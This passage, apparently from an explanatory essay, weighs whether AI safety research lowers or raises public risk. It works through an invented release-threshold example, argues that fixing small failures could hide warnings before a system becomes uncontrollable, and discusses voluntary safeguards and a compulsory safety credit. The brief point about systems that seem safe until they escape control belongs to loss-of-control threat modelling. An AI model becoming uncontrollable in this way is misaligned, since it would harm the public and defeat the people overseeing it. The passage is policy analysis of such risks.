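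Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer will release a system if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent. The developer would bear only a small part of the harm, so it accepts far more risk than the public would. Without further research, the chance would be 10 per cent and the developer would wait. Research lowers the chance to 4 per cent, and the developer releases the system. The research has made the system safer but raised the public's risk from 0 to 4 per cent. If the developer would have released the system at 10 per cent anyway, the same research has cut the public's risk from 10 to 4 per cent.

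The argument therefore depends on what the developer would have done without the research and on how systems fail. If partly successful research makes failures milder, more research generally helps. If a system looks safe until it suddenly becomes uncontrollable, fixing small failures could remove the warnings that would have made people cautious. Research that companies would do anyway makes less difference either way than theoretical work that no company has a commercial reason to fund.

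Defenders of safety research reply that people should continue it while its value is uncertain, because stopping a programme is easier than starting one. One critic answers that stopping is often harder, because people who earn their living from a programme resist ending it. Besides making systems safe to sell, research can help developers, governments and the public agree on how dangerous a system is. This matters because the company that most underestimates the danger is likely to release first.

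Some people worry instead that research slows the wrong companies. If new safeguards are costly and voluntary, careful developers adopt them and lose time, while careless ones do not and may take the lead. One writer who makes this argument concedes that its weakest premise is that caution makes a developer slower. Customers may prefer the more reliable product, for instance. Still, a compulsory safety credit would have one advantage over voluntary safeguards, because careless developers would have to pay for it too, provided the regulator could block releases without credits.
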